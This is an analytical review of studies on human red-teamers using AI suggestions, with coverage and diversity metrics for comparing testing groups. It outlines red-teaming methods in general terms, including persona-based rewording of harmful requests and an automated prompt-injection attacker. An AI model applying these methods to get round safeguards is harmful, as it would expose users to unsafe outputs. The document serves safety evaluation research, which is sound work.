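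Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) ran the closest follow-up to the Weaver experiment, described in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* They asked 71 students, most with no red-teaming experience, to look for failures in a shopping chatbot. Each student worked for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. The AI proposed messages to send to the chatbot, pointed out possible failures in the replies and drafted the reports.

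As with Weaver, individual testers covered more ground with the AI's help. They used 3.3 different tactics on average instead of 2.5, and asked about 3.1 categories of product instead of 2.5. But the number of kinds of failure they targeted, which is closest to what Weaver's clusters measured, rose only from 2.4 to 2.6, which was not statistically significant. The AI seems to have broadened how people tested more than what they tested, which makes sense because testers chose the kinds of failure themselves and the AI wrote messages to match.

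Help added no new categories for the group as a whole, because the 71 students together tried every tactic and every kind of failure on the researchers' lists with or without it. It did spread the rarer tactics more widely. Four of the tactics were each tried by three or fewer people without help, but every tactic was tried by at least four people with it. This is useful if a failure appears only when several people look for it.

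However, the study by Park and colleagues could hardly have found a gain or a loss for the group. It used only eight categories of failure, such as "safety" and "privacy", and 71 people covered them all unaided, which left no room for improvement. Categories this broad would also hide a change like the one from STEM to violence. If testers had switched from asking about children's car seats to asking about herbal supplements, both topics would still have counted as safety.

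Unlike in the Weaver experiment, AI help also increased the share of successful attacks, from 4.0% to 14.2%. Some of the increase may reflect how testers judged the replies, since they decided themselves whether an attack had succeeded and, with help, could see the AI's verdict first. When the AI flagged a failure, testers recorded the same kind of failure 96% of the time.

The students' comments are more direct evidence of anchoring than anything in the Weaver study. Six described being anchored by the suggestions, and one said that after using a few of the AI's prompts, they began to write their own in a similar style. But 24 said the suggestions had helped them think of attacks they might not otherwise have imagined. One student found the suggestions a good starting point when they had no ideas, but less useful when they already had a clear one.

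The participants' behavior may be more informative than what they noticed. Thirty-three of the 71 sent only messages that the AI had written, while 21 ignored its suggestions completely. During those 12 minutes, the first group tested only what the AI proposed, even if they could have thought of other things to test. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among people testing the security of a computer network. Testers with an AI assistant found more weaknesses but tended to follow the same paths, and none of them got in by a route that two unaided testers had used.

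## Three other studies of testers working with AI suggestions

Yu and colleagues could spot the missing route only because half of their 40 testers had worked without an AI assistant. Three other studies of AI suggestions didn't compare what a whole group covered with and without help, so they can't show whether the group gained or lost topics. They do describe in some detail how individual testers used the suggestions. Some testers adopted them unchanged, while others used them to come up with their own ideas.

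### How AdaTest suggests tests

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, the tool that participants had throughout the Weaver experiment. The tester starts with a few tests on one topic. AdaTest puts about seven of them into a prompt for a language model (GPT-3 at the time), which writes 25 to 150 similar tests. It then runs these on the model under test and ranks them by how close they come to making that model fail. The tester looks at the top few and keeps the valid ones, which AdaTest can use in its next prompt.

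Each round starts from the most promising tests so far. One user was trying to get a sentiment classifier to label negative reviews as positive. The classifier gave "This is not good" no chance of being positive. After accepting a few suggestions, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier labeled positive with 94% confidence.

AdaTest in effect automates local search. Ten specialists found about five times as many failures per minute with it as with an earlier tool. Twenty-four people with no technical background found about ten times as many with it as when they wrote tests themselves. They always used AdaTest second, however, so practice may explain part of the gain. The researchers chose the topics in advance in both experiments, so the results measure how quickly people found failures within a topic, not how many topics they would have tried.

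AdaTest may also add variety within a topic. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked a bilingual speaker to look for translations with the wrong grammatical gender. Working alone, the speaker combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about relatives and jobs. With AdaTest, the same speaker found errors involving 30 subjects and 27 predicates, such as a woman in a red dress who is somebody's best friend. This is only one person, but the suggestions clearly led them away from the first examples that came to mind.

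### Thirteen topics or none

In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) extended the tool to give testers more control over the suggestions. In the extended version, AdaTest++, testers can ask for tests in ordinary language or fill in one of five templates, which the researchers based on the strategies of six experts. Testers can use one template to request a list of the kinds of test within an area, much like Weaver's suggested concepts. A tree of folders shows which topics the tester has created and how many tests passed or failed in each.

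Six employees of a technology company used AdaTest++ for 30 minutes each. The researchers randomly assigned three of them to test a commercial sentiment classifier for bias against particular groups. These three started with folders for 13 topics from earlier research, such as age and body type. The other three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3. They received two examples of failures but no list of topics.

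The three testers with the list did no open exploration. Each picked a topic from it and looked for failures there. The other three began with whatever was at hand. One noticed a children's maths textbook nearby and asked the bot arithmetic questions, while another thought of their usual web searches and asked about restaurants in Seattle.

As the session went on, these three testers took more of their ideas from the AI's suggestions. One was looking into something else when the bot answered a suggested question by repeating it, and the tester opened a new folder for that kind of failure. Another came across a wrong answer about the legal drinking age in Texas.

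| Average per person | Classifier, 13 topics supplied | Bot, no topics supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Failures from tests the person wrote | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Topic folders created | 3.3 | 5.6 |

The two figures in the last row aren't comparable, so they don't show that the list reduced the number of topics. People with the list created 3.3 folders on top of the 13 they already had, so someone who tested five of the supplied topics and added none would have scored zero. The folders also differed in kind. Those for the classifier were mostly subjects, such as "Catholic" or "IT work", while many of those for the bot were types of failure, such as "Model cannot do Math".

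The tasks also differed. The instructions for the classifier limited the search to bias against groups, which would have narrowed it even without a list. Three people per task were too few to separate the effect of the list from the effects of the instructions or individual habits.

People still came up with their own ideas while using the list. One participant suspected that the classifier read something negative into any explanation of a stigmatised situation, and tested this in several of the supplied topics. A single request for sentences about people's criminal histories produced eight failures. Another participant went from religion to Catholicism to news about female priests. According to Rastogi and colleagues, some of the failures found in this task, such as those involving Catholicism, abortion and gun control, had received little attention in earlier research. The supplied topics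 seem to have determined which subjects people tested, but people were fairly free to choose what to try within them.

Across both tasks, the two people who created the most topics, and the most varied ones, relied heavily on AI suggestions. One of them had the list and the other didn't. This is some evidence against the idea that suggestions always narrow a search, but it doesn't show that they caused the variety. Someone keen to explore might create more topics and also ask for more suggestions. Experience could also play a part, since people who had used generative models more found more of the bot's failures.

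The six participants created 27 topics, with only two overlaps. This is weak evidence of good coverage, because half of the participants tested a different model for a different kind of fault from the other half, so there was little opportunity for overlap. Nobody did either task without AI suggestions, so Rastogi and colleagues could only compare the rate of 0.83 failures a minute with rates from earlier studies, which used other tasks.

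### Confirmation bias

Rastogi and colleagues describe confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and neglect evidence against it, in three of their six participants. One suspected that the classifier was biased against Mormons and asked the AI for sentences showing bias against them. If the classifier labelled these as negative, it might only have been responding to their hostile wording, so neutral sentences about Mormons would have been a better test. Two other participants thought the bot was bad at arithmetic and didn't save the questions it answered correctly.

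Rastogi and colleagues note that Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *What Did My AI Learn?*, had already seen people fit evidence to their existing theories about a model.

AdaTest's ranking could make this bias worse. Suppose the AI writes 100 neutral sentences about a religion and the classifier wrongly labels eight of them as negative. A tester who looks only at the ten highest-ranked sentences will see all eight failures and two passes. The ranking is sensible for finding failures quickly, but a tester who forgets about it will think the failure rate is 80% when it is 8%.

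Confirmation bias mainly affects what testers conclude about a topic they have chosen. It could also reduce coverage if they keep collecting examples of a failure they have already established. Participants had trouble deciding when they had enough evidence to move on, but the study didn't measure how much extra time they spent or which other topics they might have tried.

### Vipera and the auditing of images

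*Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) studied people testing an image generator. Users of its tool enter a prompt such as "A cinematic photo of a doctor", generate a batch of images and choose criteria for comparing them, such as the doctor's gender. An AI model labels the images by each criterion, and the tool charts the results. These criteria are the study's closest equivalent to topics.

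Vipera provides a visual map of what the images contain, arranged as a tree, with "doctor" as a branch of "foreground", for example. It also offers AI suggestions. The AI may point out two images that differ and propose a criterion, such as whether the doctor has a stethoscope, or it may propose a new prompt with "nurse" in place of "doctor".

The participants were 20 students and four expert auditors. Each used three versions of the tool for 15 minutes at a time. The first version was plain, the second had only the map for half the participants and only the AI suggestions for the other half, and the third had both. Each person began all three sessions with the same prompt.

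The suggestions made the work feel easier. Among the 12 people who got them in the second session, ratings of mental demand fell sharply compared with the first (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple comparisons). Practice is unlikely to fully explain this, because the 12 people who had the map instead showed no such drop, and their median rating rose slightly. When the researchers compared the full version with the plain one for all 24 people, the fall in mental demand narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), perhaps because the map added back work that the suggestions had saved.

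Participants used more criteria with either kind of help than with neither, and they used the most with both. They also tried more prompts, but mainly when they had AI suggestions.

| | Plain version | Map only | Suggestions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria written by AI | – | – | 87.2% | 78.4% |
| Share of prompts written by AI | – | – | 61.8% | 50.8% |
| Bookmarked images or charts per prompt | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

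The first row implies that people probably came up with fewer criteria of their own when they had suggestions. With suggestions only, they wrote just 12.8% of the criteria. Someone who had thought of five criteria in the plain version would have needed

5 / 0.128 ≈ 39

criteria in the second session for five to be their own. That is one every 23 seconds for 15 minutes.

One possible reason is that accepting suggestions took the place of thinking up criteria. This is more likely than people having used up their ideas in the first session, because those who had only the map in the second session used more criteria than before, with no AI suggestions to accept. They evidently still had ideas or got some from the map. Topics didn't necessarily disappear, because the AI may have proposed some of the criteria people would have written anyway.

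The evidence about prompts is less clear. With both kinds of help, people wrote about half of their prompts themselves, so if the total doubled, they wrote as many as before. Huang and colleagues think people wanted more control over prompts than over criteria. The prompts within each session were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.904. This is weak evidence of a narrow search, because participants had to stay on the subject of their first prompt and the AI's suggestions changed only a word or phrase.

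Huang and colleagues used bookmarks as a rough count of insights. When people had AI suggestions, they had more criteria but made fewer bookmarks. Participants said they had spent more of their effort exploring, which may have left less time for saving what they found. The AI's criteria may also have been less revealing, or people may have found the most striking faults in the first session.

### What Vipera's users said about relying on AI

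Most participants told the interviewers that the suggestions inspired them and saved effort. Five thought the suggestions could become repetitive, dull or nonsensical over time. An expert auditor said that if he had started with the AI's help, he would probably have relied on it and missed what he learned from looking at the images, "since I am a lazy person". The study could not test his guess because everyone spent 15 minutes working unaided before seeing a suggestion. This is a real limitation, since people who see the suggestions first may depend on them more.

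Almost all the participants combined ideas from several sources, including the images themselves, comparisons between prompts and personal experience, rather than leaving the whole search to the AI. Two participants felt pressured by the map, and one of them said it restricted the free-form way he liked to work.

How people treated the AI's labels is better evidence of over-reliance. Many noticed mistakes, but only about half tried to correct them, and many trusted wrong results. Someone could therefore seem to have covered a criterion but have drawn the wrong conclusion from a faulty chart.

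The study reported only averages per person. Six people shared each starting prompt, so the researchers could also have pooled their criteria and counted how many different ones the group used with and without suggestions.

### PersonaTeaming and ideas beyond the suggestions

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) worked with 11 people who evaluate and red-team AI systems in industry. In their tool, the tester writes a persona (a short description of a real or imaginary person) and picks a harmful request from an existing set. An AI model rewrites the request as that person might put it. The tester can then edit the result or ask for ideas for further changes.

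Since the requests already existed, the practitioners did not have to come up with topics. The AI mostly helped with wording and tactics, so the study provides more evidence about how people test than about what they choose to test.

Each practitioner spent about 10 minutes rewriting requests without AI help, 10 using fixed lists of risk categories and attack styles, and 30 using personas. The prompts that came from their own personas surprised all of them, and they said they wouldn't have thought of taking the requests in those directions. Several valued the suggestions most for breaking them out of repetitive patterns, and one compared using them to brainstorming, with no obligation to follow any of them.

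Five of the 11 said that suggestions had led them to contexts the suggestions didn't mention. One of them read a suggestion to emphasise a persona's technical skill and instead wrote about a researcher under pressure to finish some work. This idea is new but still close to the suggestion, because both use a detail about the person to make the request sound reasonable. Research on fixation would predict this resemblance.

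Personas may also help with subjects that testers prefer to avoid. An invented character gave testers some distance. Ten of the practitioners based at least one persona on themselves, and people writing as themselves were more reluctant to make a request more harmful. One said, "Writing 'I' felt too close".

But a character doesn't supply a real person's knowledge. One practitioner said most of the rewritten prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group. Ribeiro and Lundberg had found a similar weakness in people. When participants wrote political statements for the opposing side, other raters accepted these as realistic half as often as statements written for the participants' own side.

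### More editing, more success

Practitioners who did more editing of the AI's rewritten prompts had more successful attacks (r = 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (r = −0.68). Deng and colleagues suggest that continuing to work on a prompt is more productive than writing another persona. Both correlations are very uncertain because they come from only 11 people. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.35 to 0.94 for editing and −0.91 to −0.14 for personas.

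The first correlation could arise simply because each edit gives the tester another chance to succeed. If every edited prompt had a 40% chance of working, a tester who made nine edits would average 3.6 successes and one who made three would average 1.2, even if they were equally skilled. Time spent writing personas also leaves less time for editing, so the second correlation may largely follow from the first.

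How well a prompt works might also affect what testers do next. They have a reason to edit a prompt that almost works, and to try a new persona if they keep failing.

How Deng and colleagues chose and reported these results is another reason for caution. They say most comparisons were too small to be informative and that they reported only the relationship that held up, which tends to make it look stronger than it is. They also cite one participant as having many personas and no successes, but elsewhere describe a successful attack by the same person. In such a small sample, one miscount could noticeably change the correlation.

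Even if editing does cause success, it may not improve coverage, and the researchers didn't count how many topics the successes fell under.

Their automated experiments show how attack success and variety can conflict. Without personas, the average attack success rate across six models was 15.3%. Having an AI model rewrite every request in the voice of one historian raised this to 25.7% but slightly reduced the variety of the wording. Generating new expert personas during the search raised the success rate less, to 22.3%, but increased the variety. The measure of variety counts shared words, not topics. Still, the results suggest that people shouldn't give up writing new personas just because a few testers who wrote many had little success.

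The study doesn't fairly compare working with and without AI. Everyone used the persona tool last, so they came to it with practice and ideas from the earlier sessions. They also used it for three times as long as they had worked alone. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects from the effect of the tool.

### Provocations or substitutes

Deng and colleagues conclude that suggestions should be "provocations, not prescriptions". On this view, a good suggestion is plausible but unexpected, and is useful mainly because it gets testers to think of something else. The AdaTest++ study seems to conflict with this, since the people given a list of topics didn't look beyond it.

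The two findings are compatible because the suggestions differed in form and timing. The testers had the 13 topics before they began, so the topics probably seemed like part of the assignment. The practitioners in the persona study saw suggestions only after writing something themselves, and they didn't have to use any. People may treat an organiser's list as the limits of the job but a passing suggestion as optional.

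AdaTest++ also shows how the model responds to a suggested test, so testers can come across unexpected failures that a bare list of topics couldn't reveal. The tester who discovered that the bot repeated questions learned this from the bot's answer, and no suggestion had named that kind of failure.

The main weakness of the case for provocations is that it relies on testers' accounts of their own thinking, and it is hard to know which ideas you would have had without help. The logs from Vipera are better evidence of behaviour, and they show that people mostly used the AI's criteria. However, accepting a criterion took little effort, and people could still have made their own observations from the resulting charts.

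*It makes you think* (2025) uses "provocations" differently, to mean AI-written text that critiques an AI's suggestions and offers alternatives. The researchers tested these with 24 people using AI to draw up shortlists. They saw signs of more critical thinking, but left measuring the effect to later work. The experiment makes it more plausible that a well-designed prompt can stop people from accepting suggestions passively, but it doesn't show that they would then test more topics.

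The experiment by Yu and colleagues gives reason to doubt that letting testers depart from suggestions is enough. Their testers could redirect the AI assistant at any time, and sometimes did, which opened up new lines of attack. But their paths still tended to converge, and the highest-scoring individual worked without the assistant. Testing a computer network differs from testing a chatbot, but chatbot testers could easily converge on the same topics in a similar way. If a few testers develop a suggestion into something new while most accept it unchanged, the few will truthfully report that it inspired them, but the group may still cover less than it would have without help.

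## How to detect a shift in coverage

Suggestions can change which topics a group tests without changing how many it tests. For example, if two groups of testers each write 60 tests for the same model, one unaided and the other with a list of suggestions, they might cover the same number of topics but different ones.

| Topic | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 24 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
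| With suggestions | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

Each group reaches five of the six topics, and together they reach all six. The unaided testers never try F, and the testers with suggestions never try A, the unaided group's favourite.

An organiser would want to know how many topics each group covered, how evenly it divided its tests among them, and which topics they were. Most common measures cover only the number of topics and the evenness of testing, and the two groups score the same on those measures.

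### How many topics and how evenly

The simplest measure is the cluster count, the number of clusters that contain at least one test. It is five for both groups. A cluster with one test counts as much as one with 24.

Entropy also takes evenness into account. Write *p* for the share of a group's tests that go to a topic. Then, summing over the topics it reached,

entropy = −Σ (*p* × ln *p*)

The entropy is zero if all the tests are on one topic, and it rises as the group covers more topics or divides its tests more evenly among them. The unaided group's shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 1.47. Raising *e* to that power gives about 4.35, so these tests are as varied as tests divided equally among about 4.35 topics.

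*Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) divides the entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of regions available. With six topics available, the unaided group would score 1.47 / ln 6 ≈ 0.82 out of 1. The score is easy to read, but it requires a fixed list of topics.

The Gini-Simpson index is

1 − Σ *p*²

One minus the sum of the squared topic shares is the chance that two tests picked at random, with replacement, are on different topics. It is 0.74 for the unaided group. Rare topics hardly affect it. A topic with 1% of the tests adds only 0.0001 to the sum of squares but 0.046 to the entropy, so entropy is more sensitive to small topics.

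The group with suggestions has the same five shares in a different order, so its entropy is also 1.47 and its index is also 0.74.

Even coverage isn't always desirable, since a company may have good reason to test for dangerous medical advice more often than for film spoilers. In *Persona Generators*, which concerns simulated people, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) distinguish covering the full range of possibilities from matching how common each one is. They argue that stress-testing needs the full range, because rare cases often cause the critical failures. One of their measures, the radius of the largest empty region, suits a red team better than a measure of evenness.

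### How far apart the topics are

The measures so far treat two kinds of fraud as being as different as fraud and medical advice. Embeddings allow researchers to take similarity into account. The most common way is to average the distance *d* between every pair of tests, where *d* is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity. For *n* tests,

mean pairwise distance = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ *d*

If tests on the same topic were 0 apart and tests on different topics were 1 apart, both groups in the example would score 0.75.

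This average can be higher for a narrow search than for a broad one. Suppose one team divides its tests equally between two topics that are 0.9 apart. About half the pairs of tests are on different topics, so the mean distance is about 0.45. Another team divides its tests equally among ten topics, each 0.4 from the others. Nine tenths of its pairs are on different topics, but the mean distance is only about 0.36.

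*The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced a measure that works more like a count. It starts from a table of the similarities between all the tests, divides every entry by *n*, and finds the table's eigenvalues, a set of numbers that describe how much of the variety lies in each independent direction. The eigenvalues, written λ, add up to 1 just as shares do, and the score is

Vendi score = *e* to the power of −Σ (λ × ln λ)

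If the topics have nothing in common and all tests on the same topic are identical, the eigenvalues equal the topic shares. Both groups then score 4.35, as they did with ordinary entropy. Similar topics count for less. Two equally common topics with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.75 topics, and two with a similarity of 0.9, such as "equal pay" and "equal wages", count as 1.22.

### A benchmark of 21 measures

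Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested whether such measures respond correctly to changes in diversity. They varied one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were. For each property, they built five sets of 10,000 items in increasing order of diversity, then checked whether each of 21 measures put the sets in the right order. They used both simulated points and sentences from Wikipedia, with the article's topic as the category.

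Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings and computes an entropy from it, did best on the Wikipedia sentences. Its average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.88, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did so badly that Su and colleagues advise against using it. Its correlation was about half as high on real sentences as on simulated points.

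None of the 21 measures responded to only one kind of difference. So if a team's score rises, we can't tell from the score alone whether the team reached more topics, spread its tests more evenly or chose topics that were farther apart.

The results also depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance detected both the number of categories and their evenness poorly with one model and reasonably well with another. With a third, it detected evenness well but the number of categories poorly.

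The benchmark is a good reason not to rely on mean pairwise distance, but a weaker reason to choose Graph Entropy for red-teaming. A team may have only a few hundred prompts instead of 10,000 sentences, and prompts contain tactics as well as topics. The benchmark also tested only whether the measures put sets in the right order, not whether a difference in score was large enough to matter. More importantly, all 21 measures describe one set at a time, so the two groups in the six-topic example could get the same score on every one.

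### Which topics changed

Finding displacement requires a direct comparison of the groups. Write *p* for a topic's share of the unaided tests and *q* for its share of the tests with suggestions. Then, summing over all topics,

total variation distance = ½ × Σ |*p* − *q*|

In the example this is

½ × (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.6

A distance of 0.6 means that 60% of one group's tests, or 36 out of 60, would have to move to other topics for the groups to match. Some researchers instead report the overlap, which is 1 minus the distance, or 0.4.

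Another option is to average each group's embeddings into a single point, called a centroid, and measure the distance between the two points. This doesn't require anyone to define topics, but it can miss a complete change. On a map of topics, for example, one group's tests might be split equally between the far north and far south, and the other's between the far east and far west. Both centroids would be in the middle, so the distance between them would be zero even though the groups have no topic in common.

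A third measure is the share of one group's clusters that the other never reached. In the example, it is one in five for both groups. This measure is easy to interpret and shows which topics to examine, but it doesn't measure how many tests moved.

*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) describes a real case much like the six-topic example. The study compared ways of getting language models to express varied opinions. One method held a longer conversation with each simulated person, and the other put five of them in a group discussion. The two methods produced opinions that were about equally spread out, but on average 79% of the opinion clusters from one had no close match in the other.

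That percentage needs a baseline, because two samples never match exactly. When Yao randomly split the output of a single method in half, about 30% of the clusters in one half had no match in the other. The difference attributable to the methods was therefore closer to 50 percentage points. Randomly splitting the unaided group of testers in two would provide a similar baseline, by showing how many "unique" topics each half appears to have.

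Yao also compared the Vendi score of the combined sets with the average of their separate scores. In the six-topic example, with unrelated topics, the combined score is 5.94 and each separate score is 4.35. The difference of 1.59 shows that the groups complement each other, but not whether the suggestions were useful, because a second unaided group might also have added new topics.

### Equal numbers of tests

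A group that writes more tests will usually reach more topics, even if its members choose tests in the same way. Ten tests drawn at random from the unaided group's 60 would reach about 4.2 topics on average instead of five. The usual remedy, which ecologists call rarefaction, is to take many random subsets of the larger set, each the size of the smaller set, and average their results.

Equalizing sample sizes made a difference in Yao's study. Models with no assigned character produced 338 opinions per question, while models with detailed characters produced only 204. At equal sample sizes, the models with detailed characters produced 13% to 61% more kinds of opinion. Cluster counts and Vendi scores need this correction, but mean pairwise distance does not systematically grow with the number of tests.

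It is also fair to compare the groups over equal time, and an organiser with a fixed budget would want to see those results. If suggestions help people write twice as many tests in an hour, discarding half of them to equalise the numbers removes a real benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues report another useful figure, the smallest sample that matches the diversity of the whole baseline set. For red-teaming, this would be the number of tests the aided group needs to match the diversity of all the unaided group's tests.

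### Shuffle the testers, not the prompts

Whether chance could have produced a distance as large as 0.6 depends on how many people wrote the tests. A permutation test can check this by pooling the data, then repeatedly reassigning the labels "unaided" and "with suggestions" at random and recalculating the distance. The *p*-value is the share of rounds in which the distance was at least as large as the observed one.

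A permutation test requires that the items it shuffles could equally well have been in either group. Prompts by the same person don't meet this condition, because people have favourite subjects and tend to write prompts similar to ones that worked. If researchers shuffled the 120 tests individually, a distance of 0.6 would turn up less than once in a million rounds, but that figure would be unreliable. *Analyzing nested experimental designs* makes the same point about biology, where cells from different wells are not interchangeable. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* recommends shuffling related observations as blocks, which in red-teaming means treating each tester's prompts as one block.

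Suppose each group had ten testers, and each tester wrote six tests on a single topic. Four unaided testers chose A, two chose B, and so on. There are 184,756 ways to divide these 20 people into two groups of ten. The average distance across these divisions is 0.42, and 28,804 of the divisions, or about 16%, give a distance of 0.6 or more, so the result that seemed overwhelming is quite compatible with chance.

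Most real testers try several topics, so the truth will usually lie between these extremes. But a small study limits how low the *p*-value can go. With three testers in each group, as in the AdaTest++ study, there are only 20 ways to divide the six testers. Swapping the two groups leaves the distance unchanged, so at least two of the 20 divisions match the observed distance, and the *p*-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.1, however different the groups are.

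Other study designs require shuffling the labels differently. If each person works both with and without suggestions, *How do my distributions differ?* advises swapping the labels within each person. If testers work in teams and share ideas, the shuffle should keep each team together. Researchers who test every topic separately also need to correct for the number of comparisons. *Permutation-based multiple testing corrections for P-values and confidence intervals* provides a correction for trials that randomise whole groups.

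### What counts as one topic

The distance between two groups depends heavily on how broad the topics are. Suppose a looser threshold merges A with F in the example, perhaps because A is fraud by email and F is fraud by phone. Each group now has 24 tests on the merged topic, and the total variation distance falls from 0.6 to 0.2. If the threshold also merges B with D and C with E, both groups have 24, 18 and 18 tests on the three merged topics, and the distance is zero. A threshold so strict that every prompt is its own topic gives a distance of 1.

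The best choice depends on how the model behaves. Merging email fraud and phone fraud into one topic loses nothing if the model handles both in the same way, but if it fails on only one of them, the merged topic hides the difference the organiser needs to see. Researchers could limit their freedom to make convenient choices by clustering the tests from both groups together, fixing the threshold before they know which tests came from which group, and reporting the result at several thresholds.

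Embeddings can also group prompts by wording instead of topic. In *RedTopic*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) checked a standard measure of sentence diversity on prompts whose topics they already knew. Sets that used one template for many harmful topics scored between 0.21 and 0.27, while a set with many templates but only one topic, economic harm, scored 0.50. The measure mostly detected wording, so a red team could raise its score by rephrasing the same request.

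Ding and colleagues got better results with embeddings from LLaMA-Guard, a model that classifies harmful content. The many-topic sets scored between 0.11 and 0.15, and the single-topic sets between 0.03 and 0.05. Two other models of this kind did worse, and both gave the economic-harm set a higher score than some of the many-topic sets. Before using any embedding, a team could run the same check on a few dozen of its own prompts by rewording some requests without changing their topic, changing only the topic of others, and seeing which differences move the score.

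### Scoring on the list that produced the suggestions

Using one taxonomy both to write suggestions and to measure coverage can easily make the suggestions look good. Suppose a taxonomy lists five kinds of fraud and puts everything it doesn't list under "Other". Clara follows the suggestions and tests all five kinds of fraud, so she scores five. Ben works unaided and tests bad advice on tenancy, school admissions, funerals, adoption and pensions, but he scores only one because all five topics count as "Other".

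A version of this problem affects existing practice. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that his dataset was representative because it had samples from every category in a published risk taxonomy. That check can find categories with no samples, but it can't find categories that the taxonomy omits. Weaver's cluster results had a related weakness, because the same embedding model selected the suggestions and measured their variety.

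Damianakis and Psounis (2026) faced the same difficulty in *AUTOPI* with an automated attacker that writes attacks from a taxonomy of 34 techniques. They counted the techniques that succeeded at least once and found 31 for AutoPI and 22 for its best rival. The techniques are tactics, but the checks would work for topics too.

An AI model labelled each successful attack three times from the text alone, without knowing which system had written it or which technique was intended, so AutoPI got no credit for techniques that didn't appear in its attacks. Only 73% of the 132 labelled successes from AutoPI's sweep through the taxonomy showed the intended technique. Comparing the systems at 98 successes each reduced AutoPI's lead to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. The original lead didn't come from a larger sample, since AutoPI had fewer successes than this rival to begin with. The lead probably shrank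 because many of AutoPI's techniques had worked only a few times, and a sample of 98 often missed them.

Finally, they measured diversity with embeddings, which don't use the taxonomy. With one embedding model, AutoPI and the rival had the same Vendi score, 9.7. With another, the rival scored 13.9 and AutoPI at most 11.8. But on the harder scenarios, which a standard attack had failed to break, AutoPI scored higher with both models.

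The embedding check is the most informative because the labels could only record techniques that were on the list. It suggests that AutoPI's advantage is real on hard scenarios but, across all scenarios, depends a good deal on the measure used. Sample size also mattered. With eight successes each, the rival led by 14.3 techniques to 10.1 because each of its attacks combined several techniques, but AutoPI led from about 60 successes. A comparison at a single sample size could therefore have favoured either system.

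For human testers, as with Weaver, the best safeguard would be to have the sorting done by people who don't know which testers received suggestions. The sorters should be free to create new topics, so that Ben's five subjects don't all end up under "Other".

### Estimating the topics nobody has reached

Ecologists counting the species in a forest have a similar problem, because they never see all of them. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies ecologists' methods to fuzzing, in which a program runs software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail. Each input is like a captured animal, and each kind of behaviour the inputs trigger is like a species.

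The best-known method is the Chao1 estimate. Suppose testers have written 100 tests on 30 topics. Ten topics came up exactly once and five exactly twice. Then

estimated number of topics = 30 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 40

so about ten topics remain unseen. The reasoning is that common topics reveal almost nothing about what is missing, because everyone was bound to find them. Rare ones reveal a lot. If many topics have come up only once, there are probably others that narrowly missed coming up at all. If every topic has come up several times, there are probably few left.

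Forty is best read as a minimum. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* recounts a proof that the formula gives a lower bound in large samples. It also gives a version that corrects for bias, with which the estimate is

30 + (10 × 9) / (2 × 6) = 37.5

The next session may find fewer than the estimated ten new topics, because Chao's formula estimates the total that exists. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) tested such formulas on 15 answers from a language model to one question. Chao's formula gave too high a number when used to predict how many new meanings the next few answers would contain.

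The share of tests whose topic came up only once is a better guide to the near future. Here it is 10 out of 100, so roughly one in ten further tests should reach a new topic. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) uses these figures to decide when a set of categories is complete: the share must be below 5%, and the estimate must exceed the number already seen by less than one. The testers in the example meet neither condition, so they should keep going.

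However, these estimates only cover topics that these testers have some chance of trying. In the six-topic example, the unaided group never tried F and tried every other topic at least six times. Because no topic came up only once, Chao1 estimates that there are exactly five topics and none left to find. Sixty more tests by the same people might well find no others. The estimate is reasonable for what these testers would eventually reach, but it misses F, which is a blind spot for them. Böhme states the same limit for fuzzing, where rare discoveries are informative about what remains "within the fuzzer's search space".

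The formula also assumes that tests are roughly random draws, but testers don't choose at random. If five testers copy the same unusual idea, it no longer looks rare, and the estimate falls. Böhme found that the estimates worked reasonably well for a fuzzer that also builds on its own successes, and that they improved as it ran longer. But the fuzzer had months of computing time, which a team with a few hundred prompts can't match.

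A second group with different habits is more informative. If the two groups work independently and topics are about equally easy to find, the total number of topics is roughly the product of the groups' topic counts divided by the number of topics they share. In the example, this gives 5 × 5 / 4 ≈ 6, which correctly suggests that the unaided group has missed something. This method cannot detect topics that neither group would ever try, and it underestimates the total when the groups think alike, because they share too many topics.

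### Separating anchoring from lack of time

Comparing an aided group with an unaided one can show that testers dropped a topic, as they seem to have dropped STEM in the Weaver experiment, but not why. One proposal for distinguishing anchoring from lack of time is to randomise which concepts each tester sees.

The researchers would start with a pool of, say, 40 concepts, including many that people in a pilot study had thought of unaided. Each tester in the main group would see a random 20 of them, while another group would see none. Everyone would have to type in each topic before testing it, so that using a suggestion took no less effort than using their own idea.

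With random lists, the same topic would appear on some lists and not on others, so its appeal could not explain a difference in coverage. In an ordinary experiment it could, because the tool may suggest topics that testers would find more appealing anyway.

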